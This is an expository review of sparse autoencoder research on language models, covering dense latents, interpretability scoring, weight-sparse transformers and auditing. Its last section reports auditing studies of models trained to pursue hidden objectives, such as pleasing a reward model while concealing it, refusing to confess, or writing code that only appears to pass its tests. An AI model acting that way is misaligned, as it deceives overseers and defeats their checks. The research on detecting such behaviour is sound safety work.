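The fixed offset that Simon and colleagues describe could also create always-on latents that only supply a constant, which is what the SAE's bias is for. The Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B show signs of this. One group of very dense latents points in almost the same direction as the decoder's bias, or in the opposite direction.

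Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show how arbitrary the latents for a dominant direction can be. In the middle layers of ten language models, a few huge activations made a single direction account for 70% to 99.9% of the variance. TopK SAEs reconstructed that direction from a group of 38 to 106 latents. At most 2.6% of the group had a match in another training run, compared with around half of the whole dictionary. On tokens with huge activations, about 63 of the 64 active latents in GPT-2's SAE were at least slightly aligned with this direction.

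Adding an L1 penalty to the GPT-2 SAE largely solved the problem. The share of the 50 most important latents that recurred in other runs rose from 6% to 95%, while L0 and reconstruction hardly changed. The direction is therefore a property of the model, but the training objective determined how the SAE divided it. The latents in these groups need not be dense, and in Llama 3.1 8B they fire almost exclusively on the first token.

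### Retraining without the dense directions

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues tested where dense latents come from in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. They trained a TopK SAE on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, the model's last layer, and found the subspace its dense latents span. They then removed that subspace from the activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. As a control, they trained another SAE after removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents.

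The SAE trained without the dense subspace had far fewer dense latents than the original or the control, whether the SAEs had 16,384 or 32,768 latents. In a separate check, the number of dense latents settled within the first 100,000 training steps, and longer training did not reduce it.

This is strong evidence against the idea that SAE training produces dense latents regardless of the data, because the new SAE should then have had about as many as before. It is weaker evidence that dense latents are meaningful. A constant offset or a dominant direction is also a property of the activations, so removing it would remove the latents that reconstruct it, even if those latents meant nothing individually.

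Retraining doesn't directly test Gao and colleagues' conjecture about opposed pairs either. Sun and colleagues found that most dense latents form such pairs. For each latent, they multiplied the cosine between its encoder and another latent's encoder by the cosine between the two decoders, then took the highest product across all other latents as its score. Most latents that fire on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9, because both cosines were close to −1. The pattern held for TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, and for both GPT-2 and Gemma.

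They explain each pair more simply, as one two-way quantity that the SAE splits into a positive and a negative half. The two explanations make different predictions, since latents can cancel each other only if they fire on the same token. If the encoders are exact opposites, the two responses are:

```
first latent:    w · x + b1
second latent:  −w · x + b2
```

Both can be positive only when w · x lies between −b1 and b2, which requires b1 + b2 > 0. Thresholds and TopK narrow the range further. Opposite encoders therefore make the two-way explanation more likely for most of these pairs, although some cancellation could still occur near the middle of the range. The conjecture may still hold in some cases, such as the first-position latent with its many weak activations.

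### Six classes of dense latent

Sun and colleagues then looked for what dense latents do, mainly in the Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,384 latents. They describe six classes, each with an automatic test:

| Class | What it tracks | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Position | distance from the start of the text, paragraph or sentence | rank correlation with the distance above 0.4 in size |
| Context-binding | a main topic of the current text | over 75% of changes under steering go the right way |
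| Nullspace | directions that barely affect the next token directly | over 0.2 of the encoder's weight in the ten weakest output directions |
| Alphabet | the first letter of the next token | at least 90 of the 100 tokens it most promotes, or most suppresses, share a first letter |
| Meaningful-word | nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | these word types predict firing with an AUC above 0.75, where 0.5 is chance |
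| PCA | the direction of greatest variance | cosine above 0.75 with that direction |

Latents for meaningful words and for position within a sentence or paragraph are mostly in early layers, context-binding latents are in the middle, and dense alphabet latents appear only at the end. This order fits a rough progression from processing the text to predicting the next token.

The PCA class has some independent support. Sun and colleagues found one opposed pair along the direction of greatest variance, and it persisted when they changed the L0 or the dictionary size. Delisle and Tan's own SAEs for Gemma 2 2B also had two latents closely aligned with that direction. Both recurred in every training run, so at least in this model they are not an accident of initialisation.

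At layer 25, 114 latents passed the alphabet test, and 21 of them were dense, meaning they fire on more than 10% of tokens. The latent for R fires on 16% of tokens, while a narrower one for BR fires on 0.6%. The 21 dense alphabet latents are about a fifth of all dense latents in that layer, which implies about 105 in total, so more than ten dense latents are active on an average token.

### The entropy pair

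The nullspace class accounts for about 40% of the dense latents at layer 25. These latents are hard to interpret from the tokens they fire on, and they mostly promote tokens that the model rarely saw in training. However, the combined activation of one opposed pair closely follows the entropy of the model's next-token prediction, a measure of the model's uncertainty.

A direction with almost no direct effect on any token can still affect confidence because the model rescales the whole vector before making its prediction. For example, if the part that determines the next token has length 3 and a nullspace part at right angles to it has length 4, the whole vector has length 5. After rescaling to length 1, the useful part has length 0.6. Without the nullspace part, it would have length 1. If the model gives the better of two tokens a probability of 88% with the nullspace part, it gives that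 token 97% without it.

Sun and colleagues tested this by removing the information along the pair's direction. This lowered the entropy, but by much less when they held the rescaling factor fixed. This is the best evidence that a dense latent can correspond to something the model uses, because the test changes the model and identifies the mechanism. Some other nullspace latents had negligible effects on entropy, so the explanation doesn't cover every latent of this kind.

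### The context-binding test

Context-binding latents fire on long runs of text, but what they respond to changes from one text to the next. One pair of latents seemed to track facts about a casino and the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare and a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues suggest that the model uses the direction of such a latent to hold whichever topic is currently active.

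They tested this by steering Gemma 2 2B. They gave the model at least 400 tokens of a text and had it continue the text three times, once normally and once steered towards each latent of the pair. To steer towards a latent, they removed the pair's own contribution and added a vector twice as strong as that latent's earlier activation in the text. A second language model then judged which latent's examples, taken from the same text, each continuation resembled more.

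For several pairs in the middle layers, more than three quarters of the changes in judgement went in the intended direction, compared with about half expected from random changes. The judge could rarely use examples from other texts. For the 11 best pairs, it labelled 53% to 80% of cases unclear when the examples came from other texts, compared with 2% to 5% when they came from the same text.

The steering result is good evidence that these directions affect the topic, but whether their meaning changes with the text is less clear. A direction with one very abstract meaning, such as "the specific thing under discussion", could produce the same pattern, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out. Either way, a reader could not learn from a single label what such a latent stands for in a particular text.

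The six classes cover fewer than half of the dense latents. Sun and colleagues think some of the rest may be noisy mixtures of several sparse features. Even dense latents that represent real signals may not match the model's own directions, because sparsity can't identify the original directions of signals that are present on nearly every token.

### Why an L0 limit leaves some latents dense

A limit on L0 restricts the sum of the latents' densities, and an SAE can easily have several dense latents within that limit. The limit may not even discourage them. For example, an SAE could represent position in a 64-token text with 64 latents, each firing on 1.6% of tokens, or with one latent that fires on every token and whose activation strength encodes the position. Both options use exactly one active latent per token. The second leaves 63 latents free to represent something else, so minimising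 reconstruction error at a fixed L0 should favour it.

A language model also needs information about position on every token, for instance to judge when a sentence is likely to end. It may also need to track how confident its next prediction should be. Such signals have no lifetime sparsity to recover. Penalizing dense latents, as Gemma Scope 2 does, changes only the SAE, and the model still uses the signals on every token.

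The density of some latents depends as much on the text as on the model. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) looks for latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens in one language and much less often in others. A latent that fires on 30% of French tokens and on nothing else is dense in a French corpus. In a corpus that is 5% French, its density is 1.5%, too low to count as dense.

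## Tests of whether sparse features are easier to understand

To test whether a unit is easy to understand, researchers show a person or a language model some inputs that activate it, then check whether the person or model can tell what makes it fire. A density histogram doesn't measure this, because it only shows how often a latent fires.

### How the tests work

In an intruder task, a judge sees several inputs that strongly activate a unit and one that doesn't, and has to pick the odd one out. With four real examples and one intruder, random guessing is right a fifth of the time. The judge doesn't have to describe the pattern, so the result doesn't depend on skill at writing explanations. But the task covers only strong activations, and a judge can pass by noticing something superficial, such as a shared word.

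In human rating, a person reads a sample of the inputs that activate a unit and judges how well they fit a single interpretation. A careful reader can notice things that a fixed task doesn't measure, but reading is slow, so raters typically see only a few dozen units out of thousands or millions.

Automated interpretability scores replace the people. One language model reads activating examples and writes an explanation. A second model sees only the explanation and has to predict where the latent fires on text that the first model did not see. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, compare four versions:

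| Score | What the scoring model does | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | predicts the activation on each token | correlation with the real activations |
| Detection | says which passages activate the latent | AUC, where 0.5 is chance |
| Fuzzing | says whether the marked tokens are ones that activate the latent | AUC |
| Purity | rates how well passages match the explanation | whether the best matches have the strongest activations |

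A low score can mean that the latent has no clear pattern or only that the first model described it badly.

A high score can also mislead, because many tests use equal numbers of active and inactive passages. This can make an explanation that is too broad look better than it is, especially when the latent rarely fires. Suppose predictions based on an explanation are right for 90% of each group, which is a score of 0.9. If the latent fires on one input in a thousand, a million inputs would produce 900 correct positive predictions and 99,900 false positives. Fewer than 1% of the positive predictions would be right, compared with half for a latent that fires on a tenth of inputs.

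These tests also reveal little about the inputs a latent misses. A "dog" latent that fires on only half the mentions of dogs could still score well, since randomly chosen inactive passages rarely mention dogs.

### Intruder tests on sparse word vectors

Researchers tested whether people could understand sparse codes before SAEs were used on language models. In *SPINE*, Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017) studied word vectors, which represent each word's meaning as a list of numbers. They argued that people describe things by a few properties that apply. Someone describing Pittsburgh might mention its bridges and erratic weather, but not its lack of a Statue of Liberty.

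The autoencoder turned dense 300-dimensional vectors into sparse 1,000-dimensional ones, and it acted mainly on the rows of the feature matrix. One penalty applied to any unit whose average activation over the vocabulary exceeded 0.15. A unit could meet that limit with a constant output of 0.15, so a second penalty pushed each activation towards 0 or 1.

The difference between dense and sparse dimensions is easy to see in the words with the largest values. One of the strongest dense dimensions for "mathematics" had "kashmir", "algorithms", "heat" and "computational" at the top, while a sparse one had "mathematical", "equations", "theory" and "quantum". In a large crowdsourced intruder test, people found the sparse dimensions much more interpretable than the original dense ones.

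Subramanian and colleagues also compared SPINE with an earlier sparse method, but the setup favoured SPINE. They chose SPINE's settings using an automatic measure of coherence known to agree with human judgement, whereas the earlier method's developers had tuned theirs on word similarity.

The intruder task remained a standard test for word vectors. *From communities to interpretable network and word embedding* (2024) uses intruder words that score low on the tested dimension but high on another, so judges can't succeed by picking the most obscure word. On 200 sampled dimensions, SPINE did about as well as a newer method designed for interpretability.

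### SAE latents against neurons

Studies of language models usually compare latents with the model's own neurons. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) looked for more readable units by training an SAE on a one-layer language model. They report decomposing a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 latents and finding a large number of interpretable latents.

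Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, repeated the comparison on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. They had Claude 3 Opus explain 100 random neurons and 100 random latents from an SAE with about a million latents, and predict the activations of each on held-out text. The predictions were significantly better for the latents on average. They also inspected 50 latents and 50 neurons by hand, and found that the neurons typically fired in several unrelated contexts.

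Most of the latents (82%) had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer, so they were not simply copies of readable neurons.

Claude 3 Opus also rated how well activating passages matched an explanation, from 0 (unrelated) to 3 (a clean match). Randomly chosen latents again scored higher than neurons. But in four latents that Templeton and colleagues studied closely, weaker activations matched the explanation less well. For example, a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge responded weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. An explanation based on the strongest activations may therefore describe only part of what a latent responds to.

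*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) checks how much the choice of text affects explanation scores by using only randomly chosen text instead of a mixture of random and strongly activating text. Scores fell substantially, but the sparse latents still scored higher than features from the other methods tested, especially in early layers.

None of these comparisons isolates sparsity. An SAE also has many more units than the layer has neurons, and training chooses their directions. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, separate sparsity from width by putting the TopK rule inside the language model itself. They trained small models on children's stories, with the same data order and random seed, and varied the number of neurons per layer and the number allowed to fire. A language model then explained 100 neurons from each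 model and classified 20 held-out examples per neuron:

| Model | Neurons per layer | Active per token | Interpretability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, dense | 256 | no limit | 0.565 |
| Same prediction loss as the sparse model, dense | 1,024 | no limit | 0.605 |
| Same width as the sparse model, dense | 8,192 | no limit | 0.667 |
| Sparse | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 |

A score of 0.5 is chance. Making the dense model 32 times wider raised the score by about 0.10, and adding sparsity at the same width raised it by another 0.20. This is the clearest evidence here that sparse activity itself makes units easier to explain, although only for a five-layer model of simple stories. It doesn't show whether population or lifetime sparsity helps, because limiting each token to 8 of 8,192 neurons also means that each neuron is active on only 0.1% of tokens on average.

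An SAE won't necessarily find a model's readable units. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina trained an SAE on the output of one sparse layer, with the correct dictionary size and k. The average cosine similarity between each neuron's output direction and the nearest SAE direction was only 0.465. For a transcoder, which predicts a layer's output from its input, the average was 0.709.

### SAEs with frozen random parts

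If a high score comes from learning the right latents, an SAE that cannot learn them should score much lower. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, the paper with the 3,200 synthetic features, Korznikov and colleagues also tested this on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. They built three restricted SAEs:

- With a frozen decoder, the dictionary directions are random and never change.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
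- With a frozen encoder, the weights that determine each latent's response are random, and training adjusts only the firing thresholds and the decoder.

The restricted SAEs scored close to fully trained ones. On automated interpretability, they scored 0.87, against 0.90 for the fully trained SAEs. On sparse probing, which tests how well a single latent detects a labelled concept such as a profession, they scored 0.69 against 0.72. On causal editing, they scored 0.73 against 0.72. Causal editing changes one fact in the model, such as which country Paris is in, and checks that related facts stay the same.

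But no single restricted SAE did this well on everything, as the results for BatchTopK on Gemma show:

| SAE | Share of variance reconstructed | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In statistical tests across models, layers and restrictions, the fully trained SAE was better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

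An automated interpretability score depends on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines. Both versions with a restricted decoder still train the encoder, so the version with a frozen encoder is the relevant control for readability. It did much worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7, whereas the fully trained SAE averaged 0.90. Learned firing patterns seem to matter, although it is striking that random ones produce any readable latents.

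The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random direction has almost no chance of starting within a cosine of 0.8 of any given feature in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions. But a direction can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point and still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in that space typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so training can still align a direction with a feature far more closely than chance would.

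Sparse probing has a different weakness. It picks the best latent for each concept from a dictionary of 73,728, which is large enough that some latents will match a concept by chance. We can therefore infer little about a typical latent from a good probing score. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

### SAEs on random networks

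In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. They computed fuzzing scores for 100 latents from each SAE.

The scores for trained and random networks overlapped on the largest model but were further apart on small models. As a further control, Heap and colleagues replaced each token's input vector with new random noise every time the token appeared, and scores fell almost to chance.

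That control suggests that the readable latents may come from sparsity in the text itself. Each position in a text holds one token out of a vocabulary of tens of thousands, so text is sparse before any network processes it. Heap and colleagues suggest that a random network may preserve or even amplify this sparse structure, and that an SAE then recovers it.

Commenters set out SAE researchers' reply to the result in *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, an online discussion. Latents that fire on a single token are the easiest kind to score, because the explanation "fires on this token" makes prediction trivial. One commenter noted that all three sample latents shown from the random network were of this kind. Another blamed the evaluation method and expected latents from random networks to look much worse on inspection.

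The commenters also pointed out that Bricken and colleagues had already used this control in 2023, when they trained an SAE on a one-layer model with random weights. Many of its latents fired on single tokens. The others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as computer code, and were hard to interpret. Bricken and colleagues concluded that training gives a model richer structure than the statistics of its tokens.

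Heap and colleagues' own measurements support much of this reply. They calculated how widely each latent's strongest activations were spread across different tokens. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, as expected if latents became more abstract. In random models it was generally smaller and did not increase in the same way. They also cite work on chess, where useful concepts need not be rare or correspond to single tokens. In that work, SAEs found considerably more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones.

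The two sides therefore disagree less than the paper's title suggests. Both accept that an average score can't show whether a latent reflects something the model learned. Many latents from the random network are readable, so that result isn't evidence that sparse latents are unreadable. But a readable latent may describe the text without reflecting anything the network learned from it.

### How scoring choices change the results

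Chance and procedure also affect the scores. Chanin (2026, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*) scored one Gemma Scope SAE five times with different random seeds. Its automated interpretability score averaged 0.839, and he estimates that scores from two single runs must differ by at least 0.016 to indicate a real difference. By that threshold, the gap between 0.87 and 0.90 is small but probably real. But the threshold is only a rough guide, because it comes from a different SAE and scoring set-up.

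Small improvements are harder to detect. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each and compared them on 34 measures. Only seven measures distinguished between the variants better than chance, and the automated interpretability score was not one of them.

Van der Ben and colleagues varied the procedure as well as the seed. They changed the text collection, the random draw of examples, the model that writes explanations and the wording of the explanations, and compared the effects with those of changing the SAE design. Together, these choices accounted for more of the variation in all four scores than SAE design did, on both language models tested. For simulation scores on Pythia-160M, the draw of examples alone accounted for 59% of the variation and SAE design for less than 7%.

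Average scores were fairly stable, but scores for individual latents were not. Mean detection scores on Pythia-160M ranged only from 0.655 to 0.688 across four text collections. With simulation, detection and purity, however, the ten best latents on one random draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as two random selections would. Anyone who picks a few high-scoring latents to study may therefore be picking ones that scored well by chance.

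Fuzzing, the score that Heap and colleagues relied on, was unreliable for individual latents under every change, including rewording the explanation. Their conclusion and the comparison with frozen SAEs both rely on averages computed with a single procedure, which is a safer use of the score. Comparing a 0.90 from one paper with a 0.84 from another is much less safe.

In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) adapted the simulation score to SAEs for images and checked it in a user study. Standard measures, including L0 and reconstruction quality, did not correlate with the new score or with one another. Sparse units may still be more readable than dense ones, but a lower L0 is not a reliable sign that one image SAE is more readable than another.

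### Density and readability

If lifetime sparsity makes latents readable, latents that fire less often might be easier to understand. The usual tests check this poorly because they sample latents at random. In the dictionary that follows Ayonrinde's curve, a random sample of 200 latents would contain 0.2 dense ones on average, so a high mean score gives almost no information about dense latents.

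In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) compared density with sensitivity, which is how reliably a latent fires on text similar to its activating examples. For each latent, they gave a language model 15 activating passages and asked for ten new ones like them, without using a written explanation of the latent. They measured sensitivity as the share of new passages that activated the latent.

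In the test on a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million latents, sensitivity had almost no correlation with firing frequency (−0.06) and only a weak one with the automated interpretability score (0.24). Of the 1,347 latents with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on at most half of the new passages.

The new passages seem to have been fair tests. People compared 62 of those that had failed to activate a latent with genuine activating examples, and rated 79% of them indistinguishable, compared with 83% of real activating passages.

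The near-zero correlation with frequency is less informative, because Tian and colleagues had to leave out most latents. They needed 15 activating passages per latent from two million tokens, which excludes latents with a density below roughly 0.00075%. They also required that at least 90% of a latent's passages still activate it after shortening. Only 2,061 of 10,000 sampled latents passed both filters. Those latents are more common and, as Tian and colleagues acknowledge, probably simpler than the ones left out.

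Excluding latents that rarely fire can hide a real relationship between frequency and sensitivity. Suppose that latents above the frequency cutoff have an average sensitivity of 0.8, however often they fire, and those below it average 0.3. Frequency would then be strongly related to sensitivity across the whole dictionary, but a test of only the latents above the cutoff would find no relationship. Filtering could also hide a relationship in the opposite direction, if many rare latents were clean detectors of a single name.

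There is one hint that rarer features have lower sensitivity. Wider SAEs had lower average sensitivity, and at a given L0 their features have a lower mean density. But feature absorption is also more common in wider SAEs and lowers sensitivity directly, so it could explain the result instead.

*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) reports a test of less common latents in an SAE for a model that predicts protein structures. The SAE has 256 of its 2,048 latents active at a time, a mean density of 12.5%, so even an average latent would count as dense. Jedryszek and Crook therefore counted a latent as firing only when it reached 60% of its maximum. They took latents between the 20th and 60th percentiles of firing frequency and asked a language model to pick out one intruder placed among four real examples. Of 141 latents, 17 passed,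 meaning that the language model found the intruder at least half the time.

That 12% doesn't estimate the rate for rare latents in general, because Jedryszek and Crook chose this frequency band after an earlier sample had given a null result, and the study has no matching figure for common latents. The language model was also a limited judge. It found the intruder 34.3% of the time, compared with 36.3% for a simple rule based only on which amino acids, the units that make up proteins, each example highlighted. Sixteen of the 17 latents also passed with the rule as judge.

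The intruder test also missed some meaningful latents. One narrowly failed, although independent annotations confirmed that it tracked amino acids that bind zinc. Another passed and fired on nine of the 23 occurrences of a short pattern found in certain enzymes. It fired nowhere else in proteins containing that pattern, so it was very specific but not very sensitive.

These studies therefore leave the effect of density largely unresolved. Gao and colleagues' impression that dense latents are less interpretable still stands, but neither study shows that rarer latents are easier to interpret among latents that are not dense.

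### Sparse weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried a different kind of sparsity in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained language models in which most of the weights, the numbers that connect one unit to another, are zero. Weights are the same for every input, so they do not appear in the feature matrix.

Sparse weights need not produce sparse activations. If each of 1,000 neurons copies a different input, every neuron has one non-zero weight, but all 1,000 fire whenever all the inputs are non-zero. Conversely, a neuron with non-zero weights from every input can fire rarely if its bias is very negative. Sparse activations are expected to help a reader by leaving fewer active units to consider, and sparse weights by leaving fewer connections to trace.

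After each training step, Gao and colleagues kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was non-zero. They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit, or set of connected units, that could do the task with every other unit frozen at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well. Deleting a circuit's units from the full model severely damaged the model's performance on the task.

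The quotation-mark circuit needs only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another has a positive value for double marks and a negative one for single marks. A later part of the network finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

A second circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that extra text would dilute this average and make the model close nested lists wrongly, and it did. Predicting a new mistake is a harder test of an explanation than predicting where a unit fires. The extra text also caused this mistake in dense models of similar ability.

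At a fixed model size, sparser weights gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Larger models with the same number of non-zero weights had smaller circuits and made better predictions, but Gao and colleagues could not keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They describe their sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They worked out three circuits by hand, chosen because they seemed simple, and each took about a day.

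Activations became sparser too, partly by design. Gao and colleagues allowed only about one in four to be non-zero, which is still far denser than in a typical SAE. They did not impose this limit on the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to, but its activations also became sparser (measured by kurtosis) when the weights did. Because weights and activations became sparser together in these models, it is hard to credit the readable units to sparse weights alone.

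Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether a single weight can have an interpretable role across all text, not just in one task. They set a weight to zero, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model propose up to 100 rules for when the weight matters. A rule passes if restoring the weight only where the rule applies undoes at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undoes no more than 25%.

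| Model | Weights | Pass on the text used to write the rule | Reliably pass on new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' code model | sparse | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Model of short stories | sparse | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Model of short stories | dense | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M | dense | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages count only non-zero weights. The two story models are the fairest comparison because they share an architecture. The sparse model's pass rate was 1.6 times the dense model's on the original text, but more than six times as high on new text. With up to 100 attempts per weight, some rules fit the original text by luck, and this inflated the dense model's results most.

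Even in the sparse models, most non-zero weights failed the test, but many of them have effects too small to measure well. Among the weights that most affect the sparse models' predictions, about a quarter had a rule that passed.

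## Using sparse features to audit a model

An auditor looks for behaviour that a model's developers did not intend or do not know about, such as agreeing with users who are wrong or giving slanted advice on one topic. Readable latents help only if they fire on the text the auditor examines, and they are worth using only if simpler methods would not find the behaviour sooner.

### Three auditing tasks

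An auditor with a suspicious output can list the latents active on it. This relies on population sparsity, which keeps the list for one token short. But with an L0 of 64 (64 active latents per token), a 200-token answer has 12,800 activations, so the auditor still has to rank or filter them. In research notes from Google DeepMind (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues try weighting each latent's interpretability score by how often it fires, so that the average reflects the latents an auditor would see.

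An auditor with a suspicious latent can collect the inputs that activate it and look for what they share, which relies on lifetime sparsity.

The auditor can also use model diffing, which means running the same text through a model before and after training and ranking the latents by how much their activity changed. Population sparsity keeps the list of changes short, and lifetime sparsity makes a change easy to see, since a latent that didn't fire on this text before training stands out when it starts to.

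*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) describes SAEfarer, a tool for auditing classifiers. The example classifier sorts news articles by topic, and its SAE has 6,144 latents, with eight active on each token. A user can check, for instance, which latents fire on technology articles that the classifier mislabels as business.

Rare latents can mislead when latents are ranked by the classifier's error rate on the articles where they fire. If the classifier is wrong on 10% of articles, a latent that fires on only two articles has a 1% chance of both being errors, so about five of 500 such latents would reach the top of the ranking by luck. SAEfarer displays how often each latent fires, which lets a careful user spot the rare ones.

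Five PhD students who tried SAEfarer found its rankings helpful. Most also wanted to see every latent active on a given text, which the tool did not offer. Some doubted the SAE itself, partly because they could not interpret some latents or reproduce their behaviour on test sentences.

Auditors can also use sparse features to compare two models without access to their internals. *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) represents each word in a large collection of text by an embedding from a separate model and the probabilities that the two compared models gave the word. An SAE with 3,000 latents, about 50 of them active per word, sorts the words into groups, and a language model labels the groups where the two probabilities clearly differ. In two model families, the chat-trained versions predicted the text worse overall than the versions before chat training, but the method found kinds of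 dialogue that the chat-trained versions predicted better. Tjuatja and Neubig judged these results largely by inspection.

### Debugging with sparse decision layers

Researchers were using sparsity to debug networks before they applied SAEs to language models. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) changed only a network's last layer, which scores each class by a weighted sum of features. They made the weights sparse, rather than the activations, so that each class depended on fewer features. In their image classifier, the original layer used all 2,048 features for every class. Replacing it with one that used only 20 to 30 per class lowered accuracy from 74.0% to 72.2%.

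To test whether people understood the result, Wong and colleagues showed crowd workers five of the features that a layer uses for an unnamed class and asked which of three photographs best matched that class. The workers agreed with the model 63% of the time for the sparse layer and 36% for the dense one, where chance is 33%. Five features are a sizeable part of what the sparse layer uses but a tiny part of what the dense layer uses, so the difference in agreement reflects how much of the decision people saw as well as how readable the features were.

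The sparse layers also exposed a bias. Developers had retrained a toxic-comment classifier so that it would no longer treat mentions of religions and nationalities as signs of toxicity. Its sparse features suggested that it now treated those words as evidence that a comment was harmless. Wong and colleagues checked this by adding "christianity" to toxic comments. The label changed to non-toxic in 74% of cases with the sparse layer and in 62% with the original layer. The 62% matters more for an audit because the original layer is part of the model people use, and the sparse layer is only a stand-in.

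Some individual mistakes were just as easy to trace. For more than 30% of the sparse image classifier's errors, setting a single feature to zero corrected the prediction. Annotators who did not know the classes saw that feature's pattern in 71% of the misclassified images, compared with 17% for a randomly chosen feature.

### Searching for planted behaviours

Wong and colleagues could confirm their suspicion with a simple experiment, but an auditor who finds nothing can't tell whether there was anything to find. Researchers therefore plant a behaviour in a model and test whether auditors who don't know what it is can find it.

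In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game with a model they had trained to please its reward model, the system that scores answers during training, and to conceal this aim. Three of the four teams found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). SAEs were one of several techniques in the game, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) credits the success to inspecting active latents.

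Marks later wrote in an online discussion, however, that semantic search, which finds text by its meaning, was a good baseline in the game. He took this as a sign that understanding training data without interpretability methods is easier than he had realised. The game involved only one model and four teams, too few to measure how much the SAEs added.

*AuditBench* replaces the human teams with an AI agent, so researchers can repeat the audit many times. It contains 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each given one of 14 hidden behaviours and then further trained not to confess it. The agent questions the model, uses whatever tool the experiment provides, and then makes ten guesses. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone, and in 58.0% with the best tool, in which another model wrote many varied openings for the target to continue. SAEs helped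 little on any type of target.

They did help in one case. Some models expressed scepticism about AI regulation when discussing specific laws, and this table gives the results for one of them:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs out of 16 |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| SAE | 8 |
| Activation oracle, a model trained to describe activations in words | 14 |
| Varied openings for the target to continue | 15 |

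The SAE listed latents about AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about policy. In another case, it listed a latent for the input and output formats of programming contests. This was directly relevant to the hidden behaviour, writing code that only appears to pass its tests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that finding evidence is easier than forming the right hypothesis from it. The SAE's poor results may therefore be partly due to the agent, a small model called Claude Haiku 4.5.

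Szablewski and colleagues asked whether planted behaviours are a fair test of interpretability methods. They trained 61 small models to each have one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods and tried to make all the models with a given quirk show it equally often. Even so, some training methods made the quirk much harder for interpretability methods to find than others did. Models that had learned a quirk by imitating another model's answers were especially hard, with activation oracles identifying the quirk 16% of the time instead of 41%. Finding one planted behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a method can find behaviours that arise by themselves.

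One study tested SAEs on 12 versions of Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, each with one of two quirks. It ranked latents by how much more active they were than in the original model, and a judge who knew the quirk counted how many had labels relevant to it. To estimate how many would look relevant by chance, the same judge looked for that quirk in the labels from models with the other one.

| Text shown to the models | Submarine models above the noise level | Italian-food models above the noise level |
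|---|---|---|
| 50 prompts on general topics | 1 of 5 | 0 of 7 |
| 20 prompts on the quirk's own topic | 5 of 5 | 0 of 7 |

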